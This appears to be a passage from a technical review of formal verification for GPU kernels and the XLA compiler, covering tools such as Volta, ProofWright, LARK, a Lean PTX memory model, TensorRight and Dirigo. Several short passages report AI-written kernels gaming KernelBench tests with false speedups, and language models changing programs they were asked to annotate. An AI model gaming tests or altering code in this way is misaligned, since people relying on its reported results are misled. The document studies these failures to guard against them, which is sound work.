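If a library needed as much proof per line of code as Appel's conversion program, 10,000 lines of library code would need more than 400,000 lines of proof, though shared lemmas should reduce that. A proof of that length is more feasible than it used to be. Fountoulakis and colleagues report that in October 2026 the company Axiom announced a Lean formalisation of the classification of finite simple groups, about 43 million lines long, which AI agents directed by mathematicians and engineers had completed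 in 24 days. Mathematicians had long since stated and proved that theorem on paper, but for an optimised GEMM, people would first have to write the specification and the processor model, and check both by reading them.

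## How is a GPU kernel proved correct?

A GPU kernel needs the same proofs about loops and array bounds as LAProof's C programs. Because thousands of threads compute its result together, a proof also has to cover every order in which the hardware might run them. At least five projects have published systems for such proofs since 2025. Four of them ignore rounding, and none reports a proof about cuBLAS. The kernels they verify come from tutorials, open-source projects, the researchers themselves and, increasingly, language models.

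### What parallelism adds

A GPU program launches a grid of thread blocks, each with up to 1,024 threads. The hardware runs these threads in groups of 32 called warps. Each thread has its own registers, the threads of a block share a small, fast memory, and all blocks can access the large global memory. In a typical GEMM, the threads of a block copy a strip of A and a strip of B into shared memory, multiply them, and then overwrite them with the next two strips.

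This reuse can cause a data race, in which two threads access the same location, at least one writes to it, and nothing determines which goes first. *LARK* (Zhang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a matrix multiplication of about 300 lines. Each round should end with a barrier, an instruction that makes every thread wait until the others have arrived. If that line is missing, a fast thread can overwrite numbers that a slower thread has yet to read. The program may still pass every test, because on a particular GPU the reads may always happen to finish in time.

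On recent GPUs, a thread can also start an asynchronous copy and keep running while a separate unit moves the data. On NVIDIA's Hopper generation, the tensor cores can multiply matrices asynchronously too. The thread must explicitly wait for either operation to finish before using its result, because the destination may contain old data until then.

A proof about such a program needs a memory model, which is a set of rules for which writes a read may see. NVIDIA documents one for PTX, and Lustig and colleagues formalised it in 2019. Koska, Koska and Koska (2026), in *Formalizing PTX in Lean to Prove GPU Kernel Correctness*, illustrate it with two threads and a memory cell x that starts at 0. Thread 0 writes 1 to x, both threads meet at a barrier, and thread 1 then reads x. If W is the write, R the read, A₀ thread 0's arrival at the barrier and A₁ thread 1's return from it, then

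$$W \xrightarrow{\text{program order}} A_0 \xrightarrow{\text{synchronizes with}} A_1 \xrightarrow{\text{program order}} R$$

This chain puts W before R in the memory model's causality order, and one of the model's axioms forbids a read from returning a value older than that of a write that precedes it in this order. No other thread writes to x, so R returns 1. Without the barrier there is no chain, and a proof can't rule out that thread 1 reads 0. An asynchronous copy isn't part of the issuing thread's program order, so the chain from the copy to a later read must include a wait for that copy.

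### Comparing two GPU kernels by algebra

*Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (Driscoll, Dubey et al., 2026) presents Volta, a tool that compares an optimised GPU kernel with a simple reference version. It takes the PTX code of both, so the source language doesn't matter. Volta runs each program on symbols instead of numbers to get a formula for every output, then decides whether each pair of corresponding formulas is equal for all real inputs.

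Their example is softmax, which turns a list of scores into probabilities by dividing each exp(xᵢ) by the sum of all of them. The reference version does exactly that. The version in FlashAttention, a fast algorithm for the attention layers of language models, reads the scores one at a time and subtracts the largest score so far. For scores x₁, x₂ and so on, let Mₖ be the largest of the first k. The denominator D₁ is 1 after the first score, and each further score updates it:

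$$D_k = D_{k-1}\,e^{M_{k-1}-M_k} + e^{x_k-M_k}$$

Multiplying by exp(Mₖ₋₁ − Mₖ) replaces the old maximum with the new one in all the earlier exponents, so after n scores, Dₙ is exp(−Mₙ) times the ordinary sum. The numerator, exp(xᵢ − Mₙ), contains the same factor, which cancels to leave the reference formula.

Volta does this kind of algebra automatically. It brings the difference between two formulas into the form

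$$p_1e^{h_1}+\dots+p_me^{h_m}$$

where the p's and h's are polynomials and no two h's are the same up to a constant, and then checks whether every p is zero. Driscoll and colleagues prove that the sum can't be zero everywhere in any other case. With a single variable x, the idea is to divide by the exponential that grows fastest. As x increases, all the other terms shrink to nothing, so the polynomial that remains must also tend to zero, and only the zero polynomial does that. The same argument then applies to the other terms. Z3, a general-purpose SMT solver, could not decide the FlashAttention equalities.

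To find races, Volta runs each thread in turn up to the next barrier and records which threads read or wrote each memory location. If it finds no race, checking this one order is enough, because every other order leads to the same formulas. Driscoll and colleagues proved this in Agda, another proof assistant.

Volta took about two minutes to verify each of seven versions of a matrix multiplication from a popular tutorial, and under three minutes to verify FlashAttention. The fastest of the seven versions reaches 95% of cuBLAS's speed. Volta rejected three of the seven programs in a well-known tutorial on parallel sums because they rely on the threads of a warp running in lockstep, which NVIDIA no longer guarantees. It also verified a convolution written by a language model that runs 1.8 times as fast as PyTorch's. During that work, Driscoll and colleagues found 64 threads reading an array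 of 48 elements. The extra reads return zeros on the GPUs they tried, and NVIDIA's own checking tool does not report them.

Volta achieves this speed by fixing the matrix sizes and unrolling every loop, so a result for 4,096 × 4,096 matrices doesn't cover 4,097 × 4,097. It can't handle asynchronous copies, or programs whose branches depend on the data, such as sorting. It also compares only the first thread block of each program and assumes that the others behave the same way. That assumption is questionable at the edges, where a block may have less to compute. The convolution's output has 302,500 columns in tiles of 128, so the last tile has only 36 columns to fill, while the first block's tile is full. Such leftovers are easy to get wrong, as in the cuBLAS bug that dropped the last terms of long sums.

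### Code that passes its tests

Most of the other systems target code written by language models. In KernelBench, the usual benchmark, a model must write a GPU kernel that does the same thing as a given PyTorch program but runs faster. The benchmark then tests the kernel on sample inputs. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026), as cited in Browne, Lee and Salvi's *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe* (2026), found that generated programs can exploit these tests, appearing correct and fast on the benchmark's inputs but failing on a wider range. Zhang and colleagues cite a similar 2025 study by Lange and colleagues, in which some programs achieved false speedups of 50 to 120 times by exploiting the test setup. Excluding the affected tasks reduced the overall speedup from 3.13 to 1.49 times.

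*ProofWright* (Chatterjee, Zagieboylo et al., 2025) tried to replace such tests with proofs. It uses VerCors, a program verifier based on permissions like those of VST, the logic behind LAProof's C proofs. A thread needs full permission, equal to 1, to write to a memory location, and any fraction of it to read. The permissions for a location never add up to more than 1, which rules out data races. Threads can redistribute their permissions at a barrier. For a simple matrix product, VerCors has to prove that different threads write different entries of the output matrix and that every index lies inside its array.

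In ProofWright, a language model writes these permissions into the program as annotations, and VerCors checks them. This established memory safety and race freedom for 74% of the programs generated for KernelBench's first level, in about three minutes each.

Someone still has to read the conditions in the annotations. The language model often sets a specific number of threads per block, such as 256, and the proof then covers only launches of that size. Chatterjee and colleagues describe a generated program with a race that tests had missed. In the code as printed, two blocks can write to the same element only if a block has one or two threads, so a condition requiring 256 threads per block would exclude the race without repairing the program.

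ProofWright proved that a program computes the right function in only 14% of cases, all of them elementwise operations. Those proofs are in Rocq and mostly use integers. One shows that max(0, x) equals (x + |x|)/2 for every integer x. In binary32 the two expressions differ when x is 2 × 10³⁸, because x + |x| overflows to infinity. Rocq also can't analyze the CUDA program, so the language model must translate the proved formula back into annotations for VerCors, and people check that translation by hand.

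### Proofs over binary32

Browne and colleagues keep VerCors for safety but prove equivalence in Lean, for binary32 numbers instead of integers or reals. An ordinary program, not a language model, translates a subset of CUDA into Lean. Another translates the PyTorch program, using TorchLean's definitions of the operators. The proof must show that the two translations give the same binary32 results on every input.

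GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 5 each tried this on 30 KernelBench problems from the subset that the translators support. Each model wrote the GPU kernels, the annotations and any proofs that an automatic solver couldn't find, with up to five valid attempts per problem. In the table, the first number in each pair is for GPT-5.6 Terra and the second is for Claude Opus 5.

| Type of problem | Problems | Equivalence proved | Safety proved | Both in one attempt |
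|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementwise functions | 11 | 6 / 11 | 11 / 11 | 6 / 11 |
| Matrix products | 8 | 8 / 8 | 6 / 5 | 4 / 5 |
| Matrix product followed by elementwise steps | 7 | 1 / 7 | 4 / 3 | 0 / 3 |
| Softmax and norms | 4 | 3 / 4 | 2 / 4 | 1 / 3 |
| All | 30 | 18 / 30 | 23 / 23 | 11 / 22 |

With Opus 5, proving safety was the only remaining obstacle, and a failed safety proof doesn't always mean the program has a bug. In one case the program was already safe, but VerCors accepted it only after the model specified the array sizes. The figures come from one run per model, so small differences between the two models may be due to chance.

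Some of the failed equivalence proofs revealed errors that a proof over the reals would miss. Opus 5 first wrote the function max(0, y) as "0 if y < 0, otherwise y". This is correct over the reals, but for an input of −0 it returns −0, where the specification requires +0. In all five attempts, GPT-5.6 Terra computed the maximum in softmax with a CUDA function that ignores NaN, whereas the specification passes NaN on. The sign of a zero rarely matters, but a lost NaN can prevent a monitor that checks for NaNs from detecting a fault.

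In return, the GPU kernel has to follow the specification's accumulation order. TorchLean defines each entry of a matrix product as a sum taken term by term, so a kernel that sums in blocks or in a tree does not meet the specification. PyTorch normally calls cuBLAS on a GPU, so a program that matches the specification bit for bit will often differ from PyTorch's results in the last digits. Browne and colleagues say they were not trying to produce fast code.

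Exponentials require an extra assumption. The IEEE 754 standard recommends correct rounding for them but doesn't require it, so two libraries can return different last digits, and CUDA's exponential has no bit-exact definition in Lean. Browne and colleagues therefore represent it by an opaque function E, specified in Lean only as a function from binary32 numbers to binary32 numbers. For the sigmoid function, the program and the specification both compute 1/(1 + E(−x)), so they agree whatever E is.

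Applying this theorem to a real GPU requires assuming that PyTorch and the generated program compute the same exponential for every input. They do if both run on the same GPU and call the same library routine, but they may not if PyTorch runs on a CPU. Lean does detect one kind of mismatch. When GPT-5.6 Terra used CUDA's faster, less accurate exponential, the proof failed because Lean treated it as a different opaque function. The theorem also doesn't establish that the exponential is accurate, since it would hold even if E returned 7 for every input.

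The equivalence proof covers a sequential version of the program, which the translator produces by assuming there are no races. VerCors checks that assumption separately, using its own model of CUDA, and nobody has proved that this model agrees with the translator's. Browne and colleagues write in the abstract that Lean's proof checker always checks the floating-point proofs, but according to the body of the paper, they trust the automatic solver's answers.

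### Race freedom inside Lean

LARK moves the race check into Lean and accepts programs in PTX, CUDA or HIP, AMD's counterpart to CUDA. Zhang and colleagues defined in advance what each GPU operation means and tested these definitions against real GPUs on random inputs. A fixed translator then builds a Lean description of any program made from these operations.

The proof has three steps. First, Lean checks that between two barriers no thread writes to a location that another thread reads or writes. If that holds, the order of the threads doesn't matter and LARK can treat them as running one after another. Zhang and colleagues assume this classical result rather than prove it in Lean. Next, a language model groups the instructions into loops and segments, and Lean checks that the grouped program is equivalent to the original. Finally, the language model proves by induction over the loops that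 the grouped program computes the PyTorch function. Grouping saves work on complicated programs. For FlashAttention, a proof without it took 29% more input tokens.

Zhang and colleagues tested LARK on KernelCraft, a set of GPU programming tasks. The language model GLM 5.3 completed the proofs for 10 of the 12 basic operations in PTX, including a tensor-core GEMM. For the five more complex operations, such as FlashAttention, Claude Opus 5.5 completed all the proofs and GLM 5.3 completed one. They also tested 42 altered versions of verified programs, each with one harmful change, such as a removed barrier or a different loop bound, and LARK rejected all of them.

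Zhang and colleagues also tried ten GPU kernels from widely used open-source projects, and LARK verified nine. The tenth, a softmax from llm.c, contains a race in which one thread reads a cell that another is writing. The program discards the value it read, so the race is harmless in practice and no test of the output could reveal it. Zhang and colleagues adapted all ten programs and slightly changed the meaning of nine, for instance by treating 64-bit indices as 32-bit ones, so the proofs don't apply exactly to the published code.

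LARK models GPU memory as unlimited, so a program that writes past the end of its output can still pass verification. VerCors and VST both prevent that error. LARK also doesn't support asynchronous operations, bfloat16 or 8-bit numbers, which rules out many of the GPU kernels that perform most of the computation in large neural networks.

### A matrix product under the PTX memory model

Koska and colleagues define the memory model itself in Lean and don't require a program to consist of race-free phases, so they can also reason about asynchronous copies and about threads that decide at run time what to do. Their definitions start by letting a read return any value, then exclude every execution that breaks the memory model's rules. A theorem has to hold for all the executions that remain. Where NVIDIA's documentation is ambiguous, they allow more executions, which may make it impossible to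 prove a correct program correct but shouldn't make it possible to prove a wrong one correct.

Their simplest matrix product assigns one thread to each entry of C. The thread for row i and column j starts with s = 0, and for each k it loads A[i, k] and B[k, j] and adds their product to s. The proof uses the invariant that after k rounds

$$s=\sum_{l<k}A_{il}B_{lj}$$

The sum is empty when k = 0, and each round adds the next product exactly because this model represents floating-point numbers as real numbers.

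The proof needs the memory model to show which values the loads return and which values later reads of C return. The theorem assumes that A, B and C don't overlap, and the threads write only to C, so a load from A or B can only return the original entry. Each entry of C has exactly one writer, and the end of the GPU kernel comes before any later read in causality order, so a later read must return the new value.

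With a memory model, it is possible to prove a program's result even when the order of its threads isn't fixed. Suppose two threads each add 1 to a shared counter that starts at 0, using an atomic instruction, which reads and updates the counter in one indivisible step and returns its old value. The thread that gets 0 writes 1 to x, and the thread that gets 1 writes 2 to y. Either thread may go first, but the memory model requires the additions to happen in some order, with the second reading the result of the first. The returned values must therefore be 0 and 1, so the program always ends with x = 1 and y = 2. Volta would reject this program because its branches depend on values read from memory, and LARK would reject it because it contains atomic instructions.

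Koska and colleagues count the lines of proof for each program:

| Program | PTX instructions | Lines of proof | Lines per instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two threads sharing a counter | 15 | 876 | 58 |
| αx + β for each element | 18 | 1,077 | 60 |
| Matrix product, one thread per entry | 42 | 1,923 | 46 |
| FlashAttention, one thread per entry | 67 | 2,045 | 31 |
| Tensor-core matrix product (Ampere) | 94 | 5,418 | 58 |
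| Asynchronous tensor-core matrix product (Hopper) | 98 | 16,973 | 173 |
| Mixture-of-experts layer (three GPU kernels) | 120 | 5,722 | 48 |
| Total | 454 | 34,034 | 75 |

These figures leave out about 5,600 lines of shared lemmas. The two tensor-core programs have almost the same number of instructions, but the Hopper proof is three times as long. The Hopper program alternates between two buffers and refills one while the tensor cores may still be working, so the proof must show that every multiplication waits for the right copy and that no copy overwrites numbers still in use. Fast GPU kernels for recent hardware rely heavily on this technique. All the programs in the table are simple and hand-written, and Koska and colleagues expect optimised code from a compiler to be harder to verify.

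The theorems leave two gaps. One is that they show a program's result is right if it finishes, but not that it finishes. This is the less dangerous gap, because people notice a program that hangs more easily than a wrong number.

The second gap concerns undefined behaviour, meaning operations, such as misaligned memory accesses, whose results PTX doesn't define. Suppose x and y start at 0. Thread 0 reads x, makes a misaligned access if it finds 1 there, and then writes 1 to y, while thread 1 copies y into x. If the instructions run in program order, x can't become 1 before thread 0 reads it. But NVIDIA's closed-source translator from PTX to machine code may move the write to y ahead of the read. Thread 1 can then copy the 1 into x before thread 0 reads it, and thread 0 makes the misaligned access. Koska and colleagues have to assume that this never happens. Proofs about the machine code would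 avoid the problem, but NVIDIA hasn't fully documented that code.

### The five systems compared

The last column leaves out the hardware and the compilers below the verified code, which all five systems trust.

| System | Input | Method | Numbers | Result | Trusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volta, by Driscoll and colleagues | Two PTX programs with fixed sizes | Symbolic execution and algebra | Reals | GEMM, convolution and attention in under three minutes each | The checker's own code, the reference program, and that all blocks behave like the first |
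| ProofWright, by Chatterjee and colleagues | PyTorch and CUDA | Permissions in VerCors, proofs in Rocq | Mostly integers | 74% safe, 14% equivalent | VerCors, and a translation step that people check by hand |
| The system by Browne and colleagues | PyTorch and CUDA | Permissions in VerCors, proofs in Lean | binary32, with opaque exponentials | 22 of 30 with the better language model | VerCors, the automatic solver, the translation to sequential code, and matching exponentials |
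| LARK, by Zhang and colleagues | PyTorch and PTX, CUDA or HIP | Race check and equivalence in Lean | Reals | 10 of 12 basic and 5 of 5 complex PTX tasks with the best language model for each | Definitions of the GPU's operations and of the PyTorch functions, and the theorem on thread order |
| The PTX model by Koska and colleagues | PTX and a specification in Lean | Proofs from the memory model | Reals | All programs in the table of proof sizes | The Lean model of PTX, and that no undefined behaviour occurs |

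### Why most of the proofs ignore rounding

Driscoll and colleagues give the main reason for using real numbers. Nearly every optimisation that spreads a sum over many threads changes the accumulation order, so a checker that required bitwise equality would reject most of the code people want to verify. Koska and colleagues add that numerical analysis is only worthwhile if the program computes the right function, so it makes sense to check that first.

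But treating floating-point numbers as reals hides large errors as well as small ones. Volta shows that the two versions of softmax are equivalent, yet their results differ in binary32 for a score of 100. The simple version computes e¹⁰⁰, which overflows to infinity, and then divides infinity by infinity to get NaN. The FlashAttention version subtracts the maximum first and returns the right probabilities. A language model could replace the FlashAttention version with the simple one, and Volta would accept the change. Volta also treats conversions between floating-point formats as having no effect, so it would accept a GEMM that keeps its running sums in bfloat16.

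An error bound would be the natural compromise, but Driscoll and colleagues object that worst-case bounds are uninformative because contrived inputs make them huge. This is fair if the aim is to find bugs in ordinary code, but a robustness certificate still needs a value for δ.

Volta may already produce much of what such an error bound needs. Its symbolic run produces each sum with brackets showing the order in which the GPU adds the terms, and only the later algebra removes the brackets. An error theorem like LAProof's could use the bracketed formula directly, with separate rules for how tensor cores round. None of the five papers attempts this.

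### What language models change

Language models wrote most or all of the proofs in four of the five projects. The fifth, Volta, needs no new proof for each program. Koska and colleagues used coding tools with several models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. They reviewed the definitions, programs and specifications themselves, but didn't need to review the 34,034 lines of proof because Lean's proof checker does that. A faulty proof wastes computing time but can't produce a false theorem.

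These proofs take considerable computing time. In LARK, GLM 5.3 read an average of 315 million tokens and wrote 8 million for each basic operation that it verified in PTX. Better models need less. On one complex task that both completed, GLM 5.3 read 72 million tokens and Opus 5.5 read 16 million. Better libraries of proved lemmas would also help. Browne and colleagues cleared the lemmas before each problem, so the models re-proved the same simple fact about writing to an array in more than fifty runs.

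These tools make it at least conceivable to prove every GPU kernel in a large library correct, which was never realistic by hand. But the work still grows with the number of variants. A library such as cuBLAS contains many kernels for different sizes, formats and GPU generations, and a compiler like XLA generates new ones for each program.

People still have to read the specification themselves. Zhang and colleagues cite audits of Lean benchmarks that found theorems that were missing conditions, simplified the original problem, or were true only because their assumptions could never hold. They also cite a study in which language models asked to annotate a program changed it instead. To guard against vacuous theorems, Koska and colleagues prove that each program has at least one complete execution, and Zhang and colleagues prove that some input satisfies the theorem's assumptions. Neither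 check shows that the specification describes the intended function. In LARK, a language model wrote the Lean definitions of the PyTorch functions, and Zhang and colleagues tested those definitions but couldn't prove them correct.

The specification and the definitions behind it are short enough to read. The matrix product takes one line to specify, and the conditions on sizes and memory layout take a few more. Koska and colleagues' definitions of PTX take 2,629 lines, less than a tenth of the length of the proofs, and anyone who has read them once can rely on them for every program. Somebody does have to read them, because only the definitions show that these theorems are about real numbers and not the floating-point numbers the GPU returns.

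## What would verifying the XLA compiler require?

A GPU kernel proof starts from an existing program, whereas XLA rearranges each model's computation and then generates new programs for it. One way to verify the result is to prove the compiler correct for every program it might compile, as the developers of CompCert did for C. The other is translation validation, which proves that each compiled program matches its source. Nobody seems to have done either for the whole of XLA. The most complete proofs cover one stage, the rewrite rules.

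### One layer on its way through XLA

Take a single neural-network layer, y = max(0, xW + b). Here x is a batch of inputs, W a matrix of weights and b a vector of biases, and the maximum with zero is the activation function ReLU. XLA receives roughly these four operations:

```
d = dot(x, W)
c = broadcast(b)      # copy b into every row
s = add(d, c)
y = maximum(s, 0)
```

The details of what follows depend on the chip. In *XLA from the Trenches*, Cano, Saadat and colleagues (2026) describe the path to Google's TPUs and the bugs they found along it.

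XLA first simplifies the graph with an algebraic simplifier, which searches for patterns and replaces them according to rewrite rules. If the program transposes W twice, for example, the simplifier can drop both transpositions. A proof has to show that each rule preserves the result for tensors of every shape, and that XLA's C++ code applies the rule only where its conditions hold. One XLA rule correctly replaces the running totals of a constant c by c × (1, 2, 3, …), but the code for it was wrong. It skipped over conversions between number types and compared only the first type with the last. When the constant 1.75 was converted to an integer and back, the code therefore returned 1.75, 3.5, … instead of 1, 2, …

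XLA also chooses a layout for each tensor, the order of its entries in memory. If the multiplication runs faster with W stored column by column, XLA can insert a copy operation that rearranges W. The proof has to show that every operation reads a tensor in the same layout the previous operation used to write it, because a mismatch would put plausible numbers in the wrong places.

XLA next fuses the four operations into one program. If they ran separately, they would write d and s to the chip's main memory and read them back. The fused program adds the bias and applies ReLU while the numbers are still in fast on-chip memory. Fusion doesn't change the result in real arithmetic, but it can change the rounding, because an intermediate value may keep more digits than the source program gives it. Cano and colleagues describe a program that measures rounding error by rounding x to 16 bits, converting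 it back to 32 and subtracting the result from x. For x = 0.1, it should return about 0.000024. The fused TPU code kept x in a 32-bit register and skipped both conversions, so it returned x − x = 0. Splitting the fused program to inspect it made the fault disappear, because the intermediate value then went through memory in 16 bits. A proof about fusion therefore has to cover where the rounding happens.

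XLA must also assign memory to each value. No operation reads d after s is computed, so XLA can store s in d's memory. The proof must show that no operation overwrites a value that a later operation reads. On a TPU, the compiler also schedules background copies between main memory and on-chip memory, so every computation must wait for its data, as it must after an asynchronous copy on an NVIDIA GPU.

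The code generator then turns each fused operation into loops over tiles that fit in on-chip memory, and the loops into machine instructions. The program accumulates partial products into each tile of y over several rounds. A proof has to show that it clears the tile exactly once, adds every partial product, and applies the bias and ReLU only at the end. If two rounds contribute −3 and 5 to an entry, applying ReLU after each round gives 5 instead of 2.

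Cano and colleagues found a bug of this general kind in a fused convolution. XLA normally records which tiles the program has already visited, but to save a few bytes it omitted this record when one of the loops ran only once. Another loop ran twice and returned to the same tile, and the second visit overwrote the partial sum instead of adding to it. One customer's evaluation metrics fell by a factor of 100 after a compiler update introduced the fusion.

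On an NVIDIA GPU, XLA can instead pass the multiplication to cuBLAS, which can also add the bias and apply ReLU in the same call. This replaces most of the proof about code generation with an assumption about closed-source code. Verification would still require proving that XLA passes the right dimensions, layouts and number formats, and stating the assumption precisely, for example as an error bound.

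Cano and colleagues had resolved 142 bugs in the TPU compiler and had 103 more fixes under review. The top-k fault that affected Claude was also in this compiler. Most of the resolved bugs silently produced wrong numbers, even though XLA's tests already include almost 200,000 cases. Of the defects their automated searches found, 43% were in the code generator, 25% in the simplifiers and other graph rewrites, and 14% in the passes that handle number formats. These shares partly reflect where the team searched, but they suggest that most of the compiler's bugs would remain even if the simplifier were perfect.

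### Proving a rule for every shape

The simplifier is still a good place to start, because its rules are short and mathematical. *TensorRight* (Arora, Lu and colleagues, 2025) restates XLA's rules in a small language modelled on HLO and uses an SMT solver to prove them. Most rules should hold for tensors of any size and any rank, meaning the number of axes (one for a vector, two for a matrix), but a solver can process only finitely many queries.

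Checking small ranks and hoping for the best doesn't work, as Arora and colleagues show with a false rule about slices. Both sides of the rule select part of a tensor and then set to zero every entry whose indices are all at least 1, counting from 0. The left side selects the first half of the tensor along each axis, and the right side selects every second entry. From the vector (a, b, c, d), the left side selects (a, b) and the right side (a, c). Both then become (a, 0), so the rule holds. For a 4 × 4 matrix with entries mᵢⱼ, the two sides are

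$$\begin{pmatrix} m_{00} & m_{01}\\ m_{10} & 0\end{pmatrix}\quad\text{and}\quad\begin{pmatrix} m_{00} & m_{02}\\ m_{20} & 0\end{pmatrix}$$

Only the bottom-right entry has two indices of at least 1, so the other differences survive and the rule is false.

Arora and colleagues prove that for each rule there is a rank such that, if the rule holds at every rank up to that one, it holds at all higher ranks too. The slice rule shows why. With three axes, it fails at output position (0, 0, 1), where the left side contains the tensor's entry (0, 0, 1) and the right side its entry (0, 0, 2). To remove an axis and still have a failure, we must keep an axis whose output index is 0, because otherwise both sides would be set to zero. We must also keep an axis on which the positions of the two entries differ, because otherwise they would be the same entry. The second and third axes meet these conditions,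 so we can remove the first, which leaves a failure at position (0, 1) of a matrix. Any failure at a higher rank can be reduced to a matrix in the same way, so a rule of this form that holds for vectors and matrices holds at every rank.

In general, each condition in a rule, such as "every index is at least 1", forces us to keep at most one axis. So does each pair of different places that the rule reads in the same tensor. If a rule has m conditions and reads one tensor at n places, it is enough to check all ranks up to

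$$k = m + \frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

or up to 1 if this gives 0. The slice rule has one condition and reads two places, so k is 2. If the rule reads several tensors, their pairs are added up. Some operations treat axes differently. A matrix product, for instance, sums over some axes and keeps others. TensorRight puts such axes into separate groups, computes a limit for each group and checks every combination of ranks within the limits. Of the rules it proved, 110 needed only one combination.

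For each combination, the solver covers all sizes at once. TensorRight represents the sizes and indices as unknown integers and the tensor as an unknown function from indices to values. The solver then searches for a choice of sizes, indices and tensor that satisfies the rule's preconditions but makes the two sides differ. If it proves that none exists, the rule holds for those ranks.

Rules with sums need help from the user, because the number of terms is also unknown. The user suggests how to pair the terms on the left with those on the right, and the solver checks that the pairing is one-to-one and that paired terms are equal. This worked for 13 of the 17 rules with sums that Arora and colleagues count as proved. For the other four, the user has to finish the argument from the tool's output.

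### What TensorRight proved

Arora and colleagues considered all 175 rules in XLA's algebraic simplifier:

| Type of rule | In XLA | Expressed | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple arithmetic on each entry | 56 | 46 | 45 |
| Functions such as exponentials on each entry | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Sums and products, including convolutions | 22 | 20 | 17 |
| Layout-sensitive, such as reshape and bitcast | 29 | 0 | 0 |
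| Others, such as slicing and padding | 58 | 54 | 52 |
| All | 175 | 121 | 115 |

The solver took less than a second for 108 of the 115 proofs and 23 seconds for the slowest. Two earlier automatic tools, TASO and PET, could express only 14 and 18 of the rules, respectively, and could check them only for fixed sizes.

TensorRight's language can't express 54 of the remaining 60 rules. More than half of these are layout-sensitive. A reshape keeps the entries in order but divides them into different axes. When a 2 × 6 matrix becomes a 3 × 4 one, for example, the entry in row i and column j is at position 6i + j in the list of all entries, so it goes to row ⌊(6i + j)/4⌋. The new row depends on both old indices, and the formula gets longer with every axis. Removing an axis would therefore change where all the other entries go, so the argument that limits the ranks fails. A bitcast, which reinterprets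 the same stretch of memory, causes a similar problem. Arora and colleagues note that many of XLA's reshape rules use only simple cases, which a future version could support.

Nineteen of the other inexpressible rules act on each entry separately. Arora and colleagues attribute this inexpressibility to functions such as logarithms and powers, which solvers don't support, and to the difficulty of reasoning about floating-point precision. Four rules need operators they had not implemented, such as scatter and gather, and two involve sums. Of the six rules they could express but not prove, three exceeded the time limit, mainly because of divisions and remainders, and three needed algebra for sums, which the tool lacks.

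Proofs can also let developers extend a rule safely. One XLA rule merges the padding around an image with the padding that a convolution adds. The developers restricted it to cases without padding between the pixels, and wrote in a comment that for the general case "we cowardly refuse to think about it". TensorRight proved a version without the restriction. If the convolution adds p entries before the image and spaces the image's entries d apart, then merging in q more entries of padding changes p to p + dq. The formulas for the far end of the image and the gaps between pixels are similar.

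The proofs cover the rewritten rules, not XLA's C++ code, so they could not have revealed the bug in the running totals, where the code applied a correct rule in the wrong place. TensorRight also treats indices as integers of unlimited size, so it can't detect index overflow. Cano and colleagues list such an overflow, in nested slices, among the simplifier's defects. It is also easy to overestimate what the proofs cover. *Automatically Generating ML Compiler Backends from Tensor Accelerator ISA Descriptions* (2025) presents a tool that takes XLA's full set of rules as axioms, although TensorRight had verified only 115 of them.

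### Why a rule can hold over the reals and still change the result

Arora and colleagues proved the rules for tensors of booleans, integers and real numbers, but not for floating-point numbers. One of the rules that they discuss splits a sum in two:

$$\mathrm{sum}(A, B)\;\Rightarrow\;\mathrm{sum}\big(\mathrm{sum}(A),\,\mathrm{sum}(B)\big)$$

The rule is true of real numbers, but applying it in binary32 can change the bits of the result. If A contains only 16,777,216 and B contains 1 and 1, the left-hand side can lose both 1s to rounding, as in the earlier example, while the right-hand side keeps them.

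If the specification is an error bound, this rule is harmless, since both results lie within the standard bound for three terms. Other rules that hold over the reals are more dangerous. Converting a real number to 16 bits and back leaves it unchanged, so a rule that deletes such a pair of conversions is valid by that standard, and the faulty TPU code was correct by it too. But the rule changes the result of the program that measures the rounding error from 0.000024 to 0.

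Some of the proofs carry over to floating point without further work. Merging two slices into one selects entries without doing arithmetic, so if the rule holds over the reals, it also preserves every bit. Rules that add or multiply need a new theorem about rounding. Since the simplifier may apply many rules to one program, a proof would also have to show how their errors accumulate.

### Checking each compilation instead

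Translation validation avoids proofs about XLA's code. A checker takes the program before and after compilation and tries to prove that the two versions agree, regardless of how the compiler produced the output. Every program takes time to check, and the checker can reject a correct compilation if it fails to find a proof.

The method is well established for ordinary compilers. Yang and colleagues cite Alive2, which checks optimisations in the LLVM compiler framework, and MLIR-TV, which does the same for MLIR, the framework underlying StableHLO and other tensor languages. MLIR-TV replaces floating-point arithmetic and sums with looser descriptions because the solver would otherwise take too long, so it may fail to verify some correct compilations.

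In the largest experiment with tensor programs, Biberstein, Devietti and Naik (*The Output-Space Hypothesis*, September 2026) checked 6,988 AI-written GPU programs against the PyTorch programs they were meant to replace. The GPU programs had all passed KernelBench's tests. The checker, Dirigo, compares one entry of the output for every possible input, whereas a test compares every entry for one input. Like Volta, Dirigo turns both programs into formulas over the reals, but only for that entry. Since the tensor shapes and the entry's position are fixed, all the index arithmetic reduces to constants, which makes the formulas much easier for the solver to compare.

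One of their examples is a bug that random tests miss. A program should add 64 numbers and apply GELU, an activation function that is close to zero for clearly negative inputs, but a wrong loop limit makes it add only 32. With the benchmark's random inputs, the correct and incorrect sums are both so negative that GELU turns them into almost the same value. Over 400,000 sampled entries, the largest difference was 0.0005, well below the tolerance of 0.01. The solver compares the formulas instead of sampled values, so it can find an input for which the two results clearly differ.

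| Outcome | Programs |
|---|---|
| Bug found | 600 |
| No difference at any entry checked (at least five) | 3,341 |
| Out of time | 1,175 |
| Unsupported by Dirigo | 1,872 |

Of the 600 bugs, 374 were unsafe uses of memory or threads, and the other 226 were wrong results, which Biberstein and colleagues confirmed by running the programs. In 218 of those 226 cases, the first entry that Dirigo checked was wrong. Checking a few entries is therefore a good way to find bugs, but a proof has to cover every entry. Dirigo covered every entry for 1,646 programs. Biberstein and colleagues estimate that doing so on 40 processor threads would take less than an hour for 58% of the programs without a known bug, but seven years for the slowest.

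Biberstein and colleagues did not try Dirigo on XLA's output. Dirigo's main restrictions would fit that output, because JAX also compiles a program for fixed shapes and normally forbids branches that depend on a tensor's values. But Dirigo assumes PyTorch's own operations are correct, so cuBLAS would stay in the trusted base. It also ignores rounding, and by default it treats a common approximation of GELU as equal to the exact function.

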